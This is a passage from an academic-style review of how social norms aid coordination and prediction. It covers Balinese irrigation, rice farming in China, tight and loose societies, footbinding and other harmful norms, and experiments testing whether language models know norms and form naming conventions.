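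Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream and one downstream. Suppose that if they plant at the same time, the downstream farmer loses 30% of his crop to water shortage, and if they plant at different times, each loses 50% to pests. The table gives each farmer's harvest as a percentage of a full crop, with the upstream farmer's first.

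| | Downstream plants early | Downstream plants late |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants early** | 100, 70 | 50, 50 |
| **Upstream plants late** | 50, 50 | 100, 70 |

Planting together is an equilibrium at either date. The downstream farmer wants more water, but he would rather lose 30% to the water shortage than 50% to pests. In general, planting together is an equilibrium only if pests do at least as much damage as the water shortage. The farmers still have to choose a date, and the payoffs are the same whichever they choose.

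Along the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year at a regional water temple to decide on a planting schedule. In Gintis's terms, the temple acts as the choreographer. It does not need to punish a subak that ignores the schedule, because a subak that planted alone would lose more to pests than it gained in water.

Farmers have less reason to be predictable if pests do less damage. Suppose that each farmer loses only 25% of his crop when they plant at different times. The downstream farmer would now rather plant at a different time, but the upstream farmer still wants to plant together. The downstream farmer therefore has a reason to keep his planting date secret, because the upstream farmer would match it. In the only equilibrium, both choose their dates at random, and the upstream farmer averages 87.5% of a full crop while the downstream farmer averages 72.5%. Both can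 do better by sharing the water differently. If the upstream farmer gives up enough water to lose 6% of his crop, and this cuts the downstream farmer's loss from planting together to 24%, both will want to plant together and will harvest more than before.

Farmers' worries fit the model. In a survey by Lansing and Miller, farmers in upstream subaks were more concerned about pests, and those in downstream subaks about water. At meetings, more subak leaders agreed to synchronise in years with many pests, while light rains led to more separate schedules.

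By 1977, during the Green Revolution, 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali grew new high-yield varieties of rice, and the government required farmers to plant two or three crops a year. Farmers abandoned the temple schedules. Officials soon reported chaos in the water supply and pest outbreaks, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop. This suggests that the schedules had been useful, but lost coordination may explain only part of the damage. The government had changed the rice and shortened the fallow periods at the same time, and new varieties tend to be more vulnerable to pests.

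Farmers may not have needed temples to arrive at a good schedule. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, simulated 10,000 farms on a grid, without temples. Each farm started with one of four schedules at random, and after every harvest farmers copied whichever of their four closest neighbours had done best. When pests and water shortage were in balance, patches of synchronised fields formed within ten harvests, and the mix of large and small patches closely resembled satellite images of Bali. Real temples may have helped farmers agree faster or respond together when conditions changed, but the match with the satellite images does not show that they did.

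Synchronised schedules do not solve every problem, since a single upstream farmer can take extra water without much effect on pests. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining Balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, describe how subaks fine members for stealing water or missing work, and can cut off their supply or expel them. So the subaks face a coordination problem over dates and a social dilemma over water. Brooks and colleagues also point out that the simulations do not explain how subaks began. Some historians think that royal elites shaped and controlled the system, which would make it a weaker example of farmers coordinating by themselves.

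### Rice and wheat in China

If shared irrigation makes people depend more on each other, it may affect how they behave away from their fields. In 2014 Thomas Talhelm and colleagues proposed this explanation for differences within China. Growing rice in paddies traditionally took about twice as much labour as growing wheat. Rice farmers had to coordinate irrigation and exchange labour at busy times, while wheat farmers could manage more on their own.

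Talhelm's team tested 1,162 Han Chinese students from different parts of the country. In one task, students chose which two of three things, such as a train, a bus and tracks, belonged together. Students from rice-growing areas were more likely than those from wheat-growing areas to pair things that work together, like the train and the tracks, rather than things of the same type, like the train and the bus. When students drew themselves and their friends as circles, those from wheat areas drew themselves slightly larger than their friends, but those from rice areas did not. Students from rice areas also treated friends more favourably than strangers.

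Most of these students had never farmed, so any effect must have come down through families, schools or local customs. The study also compared regions that differ in many other ways. In 2015 Jianqing Ruan, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang criticised its sample, measures and statistical methods, and found that the evidence no longer supported the theory after they made corrections.

Talhelm and Xiawei Dong answered part of this criticism in 2024 with a study of two state farms in the northern region of Ningxia. The Chinese government had assigned people to the farms almost at random. One farm grew rice and the other wheat, but they had similar climates and histories. The rice farmers showed less individualism, favoured friends over strangers more, and more often paired things by how they relate. People had not chosen their crop, so it is unlikely that people who already thought this way had gone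 into rice farming. But because there were only two farms, something else about one of them, such as its managers, could have caused the difference, and testing more people on each would not rule this out.

These tasks measure how people think and whom they favour, not the strength of norms. Talhelm and Alexander English studied norms more directly in 2020, using a survey of 11,662 people across China. People in provinces that had historically grown rice reported stricter norms. The difference was just as large among neighbouring provinces along the border between rice and wheat, which makes climate a less likely explanation. However, favouring friends over strangers fits poorly with the idea that norms help strangers predict each other. Shared irrigation may mainly have made people more reliable towards those they already knew.

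### Tight and loose societies

Psychologists use "tightness" to mean how strong a society's norms are and how little deviation it tolerates. In 2011 Michele Gelfand and colleagues measured it in 33 nations by asking 6,823 people how far they agreed with six statements, such as that people in their country strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour. Participants also rated how appropriate behaviours such as laughing, arguing or eating were in settings such as a bank, a park or a funeral.

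The second measure is more relevant to prediction. If people consider only three of twelve actions acceptable in a bank, a stranger has fewer actions to anticipate than if they accept nine. These ratings tended to agree with people's answers to the six statements. But neither measure shows that people in tight nations predict each other better, because nobody asked them to make predictions.

Gelfand's team compared tightness with the pressures each nation had faced. Tightness had a correlation of 0.77 with population density in 1500, 0.47 with exposure to natural disasters and 0.41 with threats to territory during the twentieth century, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The first is very strong for a comparison of nations, and the other two are moderate. Modern norms can't have caused the density of 1500, but older norms might have, if strict rules had already made it easier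 for many people to live close together.

Schools, police and mass media could each make norms stricter in modern nations, so in 2020 Joshua Conrad Jackson, Gelfand and Carol Ember studied 86 non-industrial societies. They used ethnographic descriptions to rate how strict each society was in areas of life such as marriage, sexuality, mourning and raising children. Societies that faced more threats, such as war and shortages, tended to be stricter, as did more complex societies, so the pattern is not confined to modern nations. But ethnographers may have noticed dramatic punishments more than everyday tolerance, and complex societies often had chiefs or states that could impose rules.

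Societies are also not independent cases. If five neighbouring peoples all inherited both strict norms and rice farming from the same ancestors, they are closer to one piece of evidence than five. In 2023 Scott Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published comparisons of nations, accounting for the nations' geographic and cultural closeness. In half of them, the reported relationship was no longer clearly different from zero. This problem affects the study of non-industrial societies less because anthropologists had designed its sample to limit shared ancestry, though no such sample removes it completely.

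Density, threat and state power also tend to occur together. A crowded valley is worth invading, and people under attack may accept a strong ruler, who then enforces rules for his own purposes. If coordination explains tightness, then tightness should vary with how much people's livelihoods depend on one another, even between places with similar density, government and exposure to war. Comparing provinces along China's rice border comes closest to testing this.

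### Herders without a state

Herders in East Africa help to separate these causes, because many live at low densities and traditionally had no central government. Cattle are easy to steal, so the threat of raids is constant. In a study published in 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd examined raiding among the Turkana of Kenya, an ethnic group of about half a million people.

In accounts of 88 recent raids, raiding parties often included several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor people who dealt with each other daily. Each man risked death and depended on near-strangers not to run away. Some did desert or hang back. Men of the offender's own age then discussed the case, and if they judged him guilty, they might tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him slaughter an animal for them.

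This is much harsher than the mockery that the Ju/'hoansi mostly relied on, and it shows that people can enforce a norm across a very large group without police or courts. It fits the view that norms prevent free-riding, since every warrior is tempted to let others take the risk. A warrior also has to know what counts as desertion and predict that both the other raiders and the people at home will punish it. However, the evidence comes from interviews after the raids, and the men who took part may have had reasons to exaggerate their own courage or other people's cowardice.

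The Nyangatom of Ethiopia, a neighbouring people, show how such a society can make strangers easier to classify. In *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions*, Glowacki (2020) describes how everyone belongs to one of 20 clans and one of seven territorial sections, which makes 140 possible combinations. A section gives its members rights to water and grazing, although these usually matter only in severe shortages. Men often brand their cattle with their clan's mark, and a woman's dress shows her clan. People normally marry outside their clan, so a man who meets a woman he doesn't know can tell from her clothes whether she is a possible wife.

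Men also belonged to age sets, groups of roughly the same age that spanned the whole society and disciplined their own members. One senior generation, the "Fathers of the Country", advised on wars and helped settle disputes. But the population grew from roughly 5,000 to more than 25,000 in about fifty years. Glowacki reports that the age sets became hard to keep together, and that younger men are replacing them with local groups based on where they live and whom they know.

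The Nyangatom are moving to smaller groups, whose members can more easily keep track of one another, rather than strengthening their age sets. Their case suggests that norms do not simply become broader and stricter as societies grow. The change may make neighbours more predictable and people from distant areas less so, because they no longer belong to the same set, though Glowacki does not measure either effect. Among the Toposa of South Sudan, the system changed because an older generation would not give up its authority, and the younger one broke away and formed a separate line. Disputes over power can therefore change institutions as much as population growth can.

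### Rituals that strangers share

Local age groups work because their members meet often, but people who never meet can still learn the same norms if they take part in the same rituals. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse distinguishes rare, intense rituals, such as painful initiations, from frequent, calmer ones, such as weekly prayers. An initiation can bond the few people who went through it together. People who repeat a ritual every week learn it so well that they notice if someone changes it, which helps keep it the same from one village to the next. A visitor from another village then already knows what to do and has some reason to expect that other rules are the same too.

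In 2011 Quentin Atkinson and Whitehouse examined 645 religious rituals from 74 cultures. Frequent rituals tended to be less distressing, and societies that depended more on agriculture tended to have more frequent rituals. This fits the idea that farmers needed to share norms with more people. But farming societies may also have more frequent rituals because settled villages can hold regular ceremonies more easily than families that keep moving.

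In 2019 Whitehouse and colleagues used historical data on 414 societies to argue that standardised ritual and large societies both appeared before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Critics showed that the conclusion about gods depended on treating missing records as evidence that a belief was absent, and Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. Early societies left few written records, so any attempt to date when a ritual became standard faces the same problem.

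The connection with coordination is clearer in Bali, where some temple rites set planting dates. Brooks and colleagues add that other rites seem mainly to build solidarity, and that the yearly offerings are a heavy burden on households. Farmers could have agreed on planting dates with much less ritual.

### Elders, courts and written codes

Shared rituals and clan markings do not settle new kinds of dispute. In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield sketches how people came to handle such cases. In her account, people first worked out what was acceptable by talking around the fire. As groups became larger and more varied, discussion left too many cases unclear, and people turned to elders or chiefs whose decisions everybody could observe. Courts, contracts and written laws came later.

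Suppose a farmer digs a channel across a neighbour's field, and nobody in the village has done this before. Like the buyers in the boycott model, the villagers need a shared answer about who is in the wrong, and an elder can provide one by deciding the case in public.

The historical record partly supports this sequence. The Fathers of the Country are an authority of the middle kind, since they help resolve disputes without a state behind them. But BaYaka foragers also have elders with a public role, so such elders did not first appear with farming. States came long after farming. The dates below, in years before the present, are from Bowles and Choi.

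| Region | First domesticated crops | First state | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Southwest Asia** | 11,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| **China** | 8,000 | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| **Mexico** | 9,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 |
| **Northern Peru** | 10,000 | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| **West Africa** | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

People in highland New Guinea farmed for more than 7,000 years without forming a state. At Abu Hureyra, one of the earliest farming villages in southwest Asia, archaeologists have found no sign of a political hierarchy. Farmers could evidently live together in large settlements for thousands of years with norms, meetings and perhaps elders. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* places the general use of state-backed punishment only about 5,000 years ago, so if farming created a need for courts, people met it in other ways for a very long time.

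The oldest known written law code, from the Mesopotamian city of Ur, is about 4,100 years old, more than a thousand years younger than the first states in the region. The code of King Hammurabi of Babylon, from around 1750 BCE, includes rules about shared water. One required a man who neglected his dyke and let water flood other people's fields to replace the grain they lost. Without such a rule, neighbours could disagree about who was at fault.

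It is less clear that people used the code to predict what a court would do. Surviving court records from Babylon hardly ever cite it, and many historians think it was meant partly to advertise the king's justice. States could also do without written codes. No law code survives from the first two thousand years of ancient Egypt, and the Inca governed an empire without a written language. Judges in these states may still have made rulings more predictable by deciding similar cases alike.

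Rulers had other reasons to lay down rules. Bowles and Choi cite evidence that states forced mobile people to settle and grow cereals because this made them easier to tax. Tax collectors also benefit when they can predict where people will be and what they will harvest, whether or not the farmers gain from being predictable.

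## Norms that harm or mislead, and the limits of functional explanation

When a ruler orders people to settle because settled people are easier to tax, that benefit helps explain why they settle. But most norms began without an order, and a benefit that nobody planned or noticed can sustain a norm only if some mechanism links the benefit to the norm's survival. Harmful norms are a good test of whether such a mechanism exists, because they can last for centuries without benefiting most of the people who follow them.

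### Elster's objection

Around 1980, the philosopher Jon Elster criticised functional explanations in social science. He argued that a benefit people neither intend nor recognise explains a practice only if there is feedback, meaning that the benefit causes the group receiving it to keep up the practice. One of his targets was Marx's remark that a ruling class grows stronger by absorbing the ablest people from below. This may be true, but it explains social mobility only if this added strength somehow keeps mobility going. Elster complained that social scientists usually demonstrated a benefit and assumed the feedback. Biologists can point to natural selection as the feedback, since hares with white coats survive better in snow and pass the coat on.

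The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism behind it. Naturalists could see that animals' bodies suited their way of life long before Darwin explained why. If a practice regularly appears where it would be useful and not elsewhere, that is some evidence that its usefulness helps explain it. Elster answered that the pattern may have another cause. The link between crowding and strict norms may be such a case, because a strong state could produce both.

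### Where the feedback could come from

People can learn from their own results. A Balinese farmer who plants at a different time from nearby farmers loses rice to pests that season and can copy one who did better. This works if the gain comes quickly, goes to the person who follows the norm and is easy to compare with the result of not following it.

Harmful norms often survive because people have nothing to compare them with. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites interviews with Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation, a severe form of genital cutting that leaves only a tiny opening. They said they urinated normally. When the interviewer asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Everyone they knew had had the same operation as a child, so they had no reason to think 15 minutes was unusual.

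People also make rules on purpose. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, describe how Cheyenne chiefs settled a quarrel over a borrowed horse and then announced that nobody could borrow a horse without asking. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, spent ten years developing rules that assigned fishing places at random and rotated them. Elster's objection does not apply to these rules, because people foresaw the benefit and acted to get it.

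Cultural group selection comes closest to the feedback Elster asked for, because a norm that helps its group can spread without anyone foreseeing the benefit. But groups have to keep their norms long enough for the differences between them to matter, and a successful group may spread its harmful norms along with its useful ones.

### Rules that suit the people who enforce them

Many models of cultural group selection assume that everyone can punish equally easily and that punishers don't care which rule they enforce. Punishment can then stabilise any rule, so the models need competition between groups to explain why useful rules win out. Singh and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic. They argue that people try to enforce rules that benefit themselves, and that some are much better placed to do so than others. The content of rules should therefore depend on who has power and how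 far their interests overlap with everyone else's.

Some of their best evidence comes from comparing similar groups with different distributions of power. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages ranked their lineages under a chief and others treated them as equals. In the ranked networks, villagers unrelated to the chief owed him a hind limb of every four-footed animal they killed, and an offence against a high-ranking person required more compensation. Neither rule applied in the egalitarian networks. Similarly, merchant captains, whom the law allowed to use force, ran their ships autocratically, while pirates, who owned their ships jointly, had more democratic rules and shared what they took.

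Rules can also spread because they suit the powerful. After one southern US state introduced laws enforcing racial segregation, neighbouring legislatures copied and extended them. Rulers can also prevent beneficial changes, as Tsar Nicholas I did when he blocked railways and factories that would have made Russia richer. He feared that peasants gathered in cities would organise against him.

Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection happens and that it can work together with self-interested rule-making. Shang Yang's reforms in the Chinese state of Qin, for example, served a rising class of landlords but also mobilised so many resources that Qin went on to conquer its neighbours. However, Singh and colleagues chose most of their cases to illustrate the argument, which weakens the evidence. Power also comes partly from rules, since a chief who receives meat from every hunt can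 use it to reward supporters.

Their argument does not directly challenge the idea that norms help people coordinate, because they deliberately set aside rules that enforce themselves, such as which side of the road to drive on. But many rules both coordinate people and favour the powerful. A chief's claim to a hind limb makes the division of an animal predictable, much as the Ju/'hoansi arrow rule does. Power may explain why the chief gets the meat, but people put up with a settled rule partly because they want to avoid a fight over every carcass.

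### Footbinding as a trap

For centuries, most Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet. Starting when a girl was about six, they bent her four smaller toes under the foot and held them there with a tight bandage. The pain lasted for years, and by one estimate a tenth of girls died.

Mackie explains footbinding as a marriage convention. He thinks it began at the imperial court about a thousand years ago to keep the emperor's many consorts from being unfaithful. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upward copied the practice, and it spread down the ranks. Parents came to believe that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so even those who hated the practice had a reason to continue it, long after its original purpose had stopped mattering to them.

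A numerical version of Mackie's model shows how families could get stuck with footbinding and how they could stop. The made-up payoffs below depend on how many other families have given up binding. Natural feet become more attractive as more families accept them. Binding also becomes slightly more attractive, because bound feet stand out more when fewer girls have them.

| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after campaign | Natural feet, after campaign |
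|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| **10%** | 0.2 | −2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| **20%** | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| **30%** | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| **40%** | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 2 |
| **100%** | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Before any campaign, a family that stops binding alone gets −3 instead of 0. If just over 30% of families stop together, they do better than when everyone was binding. But each of them could still gain by going back, so something has to keep them from doing so. Mackie writes that this incentive disappears once the group is large enough to benefit its members, but in his diagram it lasts until the tipping point, which is 37.5% with these numbers.

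Reformers held such groups together with a public pledge. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the daughters would have husbands to choose from. Reformers also publicised the harm binding did and pointed out that no other country practised it. In the table, this campaign lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises the value of natural feet by 1. The tipping point drops to 12.5%, so a group of 30% is already well past it and the remaining families do better by joining.

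Imperial bans on footbinding in 1665 and 1847 failed. Missionaries founded the first pledge society for their converts in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the proportion with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably compare successive generations of girls. Mackie argues that modernisation in general cannot explain such a rapid change, because Chinese marriage and family life modernised later and more gradually.

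Mackie predicted that pledges could also end genital cutting in Africa. He later reported that villages in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading. It is less certain that cutting is a convention of this kind. If it were, nearly everyone or nearly no one in a community should practise it. In 2015 Charles Efferson and colleagues examined 45 communities in Sudan and found that many were in between.

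### Marriage or work?

Later research on footbinding casts doubt on both parts of Mackie's account. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with 7,314 elderly women. Over a third of the women linked binding to marriage, and many repeated sayings such as "no footbinding, no marriage". Yet 99% of the women interviewed had married, although only about two-thirds of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. In most regions, women who still had bound feet at marriage were no more likely than other women to marry into a wealthier family. Sichuan was a partial exception.

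These findings do not quite refute Mackie. His theory requires parents to believe that an unbound daughter would suffer, and many did. But that belief should have been hard to maintain where unbound women were visibly marrying just as well. The women studied also grew up when the custom was already declining, and most of those with bound feet had unbound them before marriage, so their experience may be a poor guide to the eighteenth century.

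Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue instead that binding kept young girls at work by making them sit still and spin, weave or do other handwork. One woman they interviewed remembered that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and warned her that nobody would want her otherwise. When they got home, her mother made her sit down and spin. The warning fits Mackie's explanation, and the spinning fits Bossen and Gates's.

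*Economic correlates of footbinding* tested the work explanation with two large surveys. In Sichuan, girls who made handicrafts for sale were 1.05 times as likely to have had bound feet as girls who did not, and in 11 other inland provinces they were 1.24 times as likely. Whether a girl had heard of a ban on binding made no difference. The study proposes that binding ended when cheap factory thread and cloth reached local markets and made girls' spinning worthless. This could explain why the practice ended at different times in different places.

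The evidence for this explanation also has gaps. The link with commercial handicrafts outside Sichuan was no longer statistically significant in a check that repeatedly resampled the data. Among 137 girls whose output the researchers could compare, those with bound feet did not spin more per day than the others. The surveys covered few elite women and no coastal cities, where the campaigns may have mattered most. Hearing of a government ban also differs from joining a pledge society, and Mackie himself thought that bans alone had failed. The rural women Gates interviewed almost never remembered any campaign against binding, which is a bigger problem for Mackie. He replied that villagers may have followed the example of urban elites without hearing from the reformers directly.

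Marriage and work may both have influenced how common foot-binding was. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) find in archival data that it was more common where men had more opportunity to rise socially, which would have increased competition for husbands, and less common where it caused a greater loss of women's labour.

If footbinding was a marriage convention, it trapped parents along with their daughters, but if it was a way to get more work out of girls, parents gained from it and could impose it on children who had little say. The second explanation would fit the argument of Singh and colleagues that rules serve those who can enforce them. Of 3,302 women in Sichuan whom Gates asked about their attitude to being bound, 44% said they had resisted and 20% that they had agreed. In both explanations, the practice lasted for reasons other than any benefit to the people whose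 feet it deformed.

### Wasteful norms in the laboratory

Experimenters can create a norm they know is harmful. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had 232 students in Melbourne play in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, a player received 30 units and could put up to 20 of them into a common pot. In one version, every unit in the pot paid 0.2 units to each of the four members, or 0.8 in all, so each contribution made the group poorer.

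Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player, the average rose to 3.4. The threat of punishment could make a wasteful contribution worthwhile for an individual. A player who contributes 10 units gets 2 back, so she loses 8. If she keeps the 10 units and each of the other three players fines her once, she loses 9.

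In a second experiment, new participants rated how appropriate each contribution was, using a version of Krupka and Weber's matching method. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, and those who had seen a group punish more tended to judge it more harshly. Players had probably learned a norm of generosity or fairness in situations where sharing helps, then applied it where sharing did harm. The result shows how a useful norm can cause harm in the wrong setting, but not that people will enforce any norm whatsoever. The harm was also modest. Contributions stayed far below the maximum, and each player lost about 11 of the 600 units they received over the game to the extra waste, not counting the punishments themselves.

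Players in this experiment could not recognise one another from round to round. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) instead gave players fixed identities and let some groups reward as well as punish. A reward took 4 units from the giver and gave the recipient 12.

| Condition | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| **No sanctions** | 3.9 | 29.2 |
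| **Punishment only** | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| **Rewards only** | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| **Both** | 10.8 | 36.6 |

Wasteful contributions increased significantly when people could reward each other, but not when they could punish each other. Groups that could reward ended up richer despite the waste, because each reward created a net gain of 8. They would have done even better by exchanging rewards and contributing nothing, but people mostly rewarded those who contributed. Kamijo and colleagues compare this to exchanging holiday gifts, which economists consider wasteful but which may maintain relationships worth more than the gifts.

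This experiment comes unusually close to showing the feedback that Elster demanded, since contributing brought rewards that gave people a reason to keep contributing. But the evidence that the rewards actually kept people contributing is weak. Players raised their contributions only slightly after their first reward, and the increase was not clearly different from zero. With only eight or nine groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

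### When people misjudge what others think

In all these cases, people could at least know what others approved of, but sometimes people are wrong about this. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others support it.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied this in Saudi Arabia and published their results in 2020. Husbands there typically had the final say on whether their wives worked, and few women did. The researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Each man stated anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and guessed how many others in the room agreed. Although 87% agreed, the average guess was 63%, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

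The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned several months later, about 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

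A norm can by itself lead people to misjudge what others approve of. If a man keeps his wife at home because he thinks the neighbours would disapprove of her working, the neighbours see a wife at home and conclude that he disapproves too. In Bicchieri's terms, the men could have had accurate empirical expectations (about what others do), since few wives worked, but mistaken normative expectations (about what others think people should do).

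The mistake explains only part of the men's behaviour, since two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Some may have thought women should be allowed to work but not wanted their own wives to, and some wives may not have wanted a job.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think is also not always enough. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66% of the women and half of the men planned it for their daughters. Even if every student had known these figures, a parent who stopped alone might still have feared for her daughter's marriage prospects. Unlike some of the men in Riyadh, who only needed to hear what their neighbours thought, families in that position need a way to stop together.

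### Prediction, coordination and origins

Harmful norms affect three claims very differently: that norms make behaviour predictable, that this predictability helps people coordinate, and that norms exist because they help people coordinate. It is easy to move from each claim to the next without noticing the difference.

Norms that harm or mislead can still make behaviour predictable. In a village where nearly every girl had bound feet, a matchmaker could be fairly sure that the next girl's feet would be bound too, and anyone in Riyadh could have predicted that most wives would stay at home. But these norms hid what people wanted. This matters for prediction when circumstances change, because people may then act on wishes that nobody knew they had. An outsider who had learned such a norm only by watching, or a machine trained to imitate it, might keep enforcing it when most people would gladly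 give it up.

Predictability helps people coordinate, but coordinating is not always good for them. On Mackie's account, families coordinated successfully on binding their daughters' feet, and none dared to stop alone because each could predict that the others would continue. The practice would have been easier to abandon if people had followed it less reliably.

Harmful norms are the strongest objection to the claim that norms exist because predictability is useful. A norm can last because powerful people enforce it, because whoever stops first would be worse off, or because everyone is wrong about what the others think. Its survival is therefore not evidence that it is useful. The claim is still convincing for conventions such as keeping to one side of the road, where each driver gains immediately by doing what others expect. For norms of dress, gift-giving or greeting, the claim needs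 evidence that people follow them more where they have more need to predict one another. If the claim is right, clan dress among the Nyangatom should fade sooner where people can easily find out a stranger's clan by telephone, even if their elders disapprove of careless dress as much as before.

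## Tests of whether language models can coordinate and learn norms

People who join an unfamiliar group already know many norms, can settle on new conventions with others, and can work out a local rule from what people do and disapprove of. A language model could be good at one of these abilities and poor at another, so researchers test them separately.

### Knowing common norms

Language models learn from text, much of which describes, praises or complains about how people behave. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested what they learn about norms from it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. Its ratings accounted for 89% of the variation in average human ratings across scenarios (88% after rounding to whole numbers), and were closer to the average than any individual participant's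 ratings.

This comparison somewhat favours the model, because a person's rating reflects their own opinions as well as the shared norm, and averaging removes those individual differences. A fairer test would pay people to match other people's ratings, as Krupka and Weber did. Different models in the study also tended to make the same systematic errors, so a group of models might not detect a mistake that most people would notice.

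This knowledge should help a model predict what people will accept in a library or at a funeral, but it is less useful in a place with a rule that nobody has written about.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had used with people. The 24 agents were copies of the same model. In every round, two agents each picked one of ten names, and both gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was given a record of its own last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger population. The populations reliably settled on one shared name.

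Populations settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. To see how this can happen, suppose that agents start out equally likely to say A or B. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B half the time, but an agent that said B switches to A 60% of the time. On average, each mismatch moves the population slightly towards A. A small group can still settle on B by chance, but in a large group the small shifts add up and the group nearly always settles on A.

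*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, which found that above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge do not count such an outcome as a norm, because they require that similar groups could have ended up with different norms. A convention also needs a workable alternative, but it is less clear that the group must have had a realistic chance of reaching it.

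The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on the model. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results in which it ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, compared with about 25% in human groups. They simulated up to 100,000 agents that chose between two words with the same probabilities as four older models in the earlier study by Flint and colleagues. In networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, a committed minority of 3% was typically enough if its members held the best-connected positions. The minority had to be 16% if its members were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

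These simulations also suggest that the human clusters that had settled on different names might have merged with more time. When each simulated agent had only four contacts, nearly all populations still reached agreement, though it took up to twelve times as long as when any agent could meet any other. However, the agents had two words to choose between, while the human players could type any name they liked.

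Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found more lasting divisions. They placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. Networks made up of tight clusters tended to keep several letters in use. When the agents had longer memories, these networks settled sooner, but on competing letters. The agents' choices closely fitted a simple rule in which each agent expects a partner to choose the letter that recent partners chose most often, and chooses the same one. In this game, the agents behaved as if they were coordinating by prediction.

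### Did the models recognise the experiment?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing experiments described in their training data. Published accounts of the naming game describe how players come to agree. A model could learn from these accounts to copy its partners, though not which name to choose.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this objection by changing familiar games. The benchmark, called SILICA, compares 12 fairly small models with published human results. Ten of the 12 formed conventions in the naming game, six of them by 50 encounters, the earliest point the test could detect. Bin Tareaf had a record of every encounter for five of these six, and in each of the first twenty encounters both agents chose the first name in the list.

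All the agents had seen the same list in the same order, so they could match by picking the first item. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 encounters. All five still settled on the same name, so they must have favoured it wherever it appeared in the list. In a standard simulation of agents without such preferences, agreement took about 2,000 encounters. The models were therefore adjusting to one another to some extent, but they had much less to settle than people who could type anything.

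A version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma gave clearer evidence of memorised behaviour. People often defect in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, which removed any reason to defect. One model, Qwen3-32B, cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. It seems to have followed the usual course of the game instead of the payoffs it was given.

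Some models also responded to punishment in ways that people usually don't. In experiments where contributing to a common pot helps the group, people tend to contribute more once they can punish one another. Among the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, punishment reduced final contributions in four. Eight of 11 models matched the human average for contributions in the first round, but none did in the final round. The layout of the instructions also affected results. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description.

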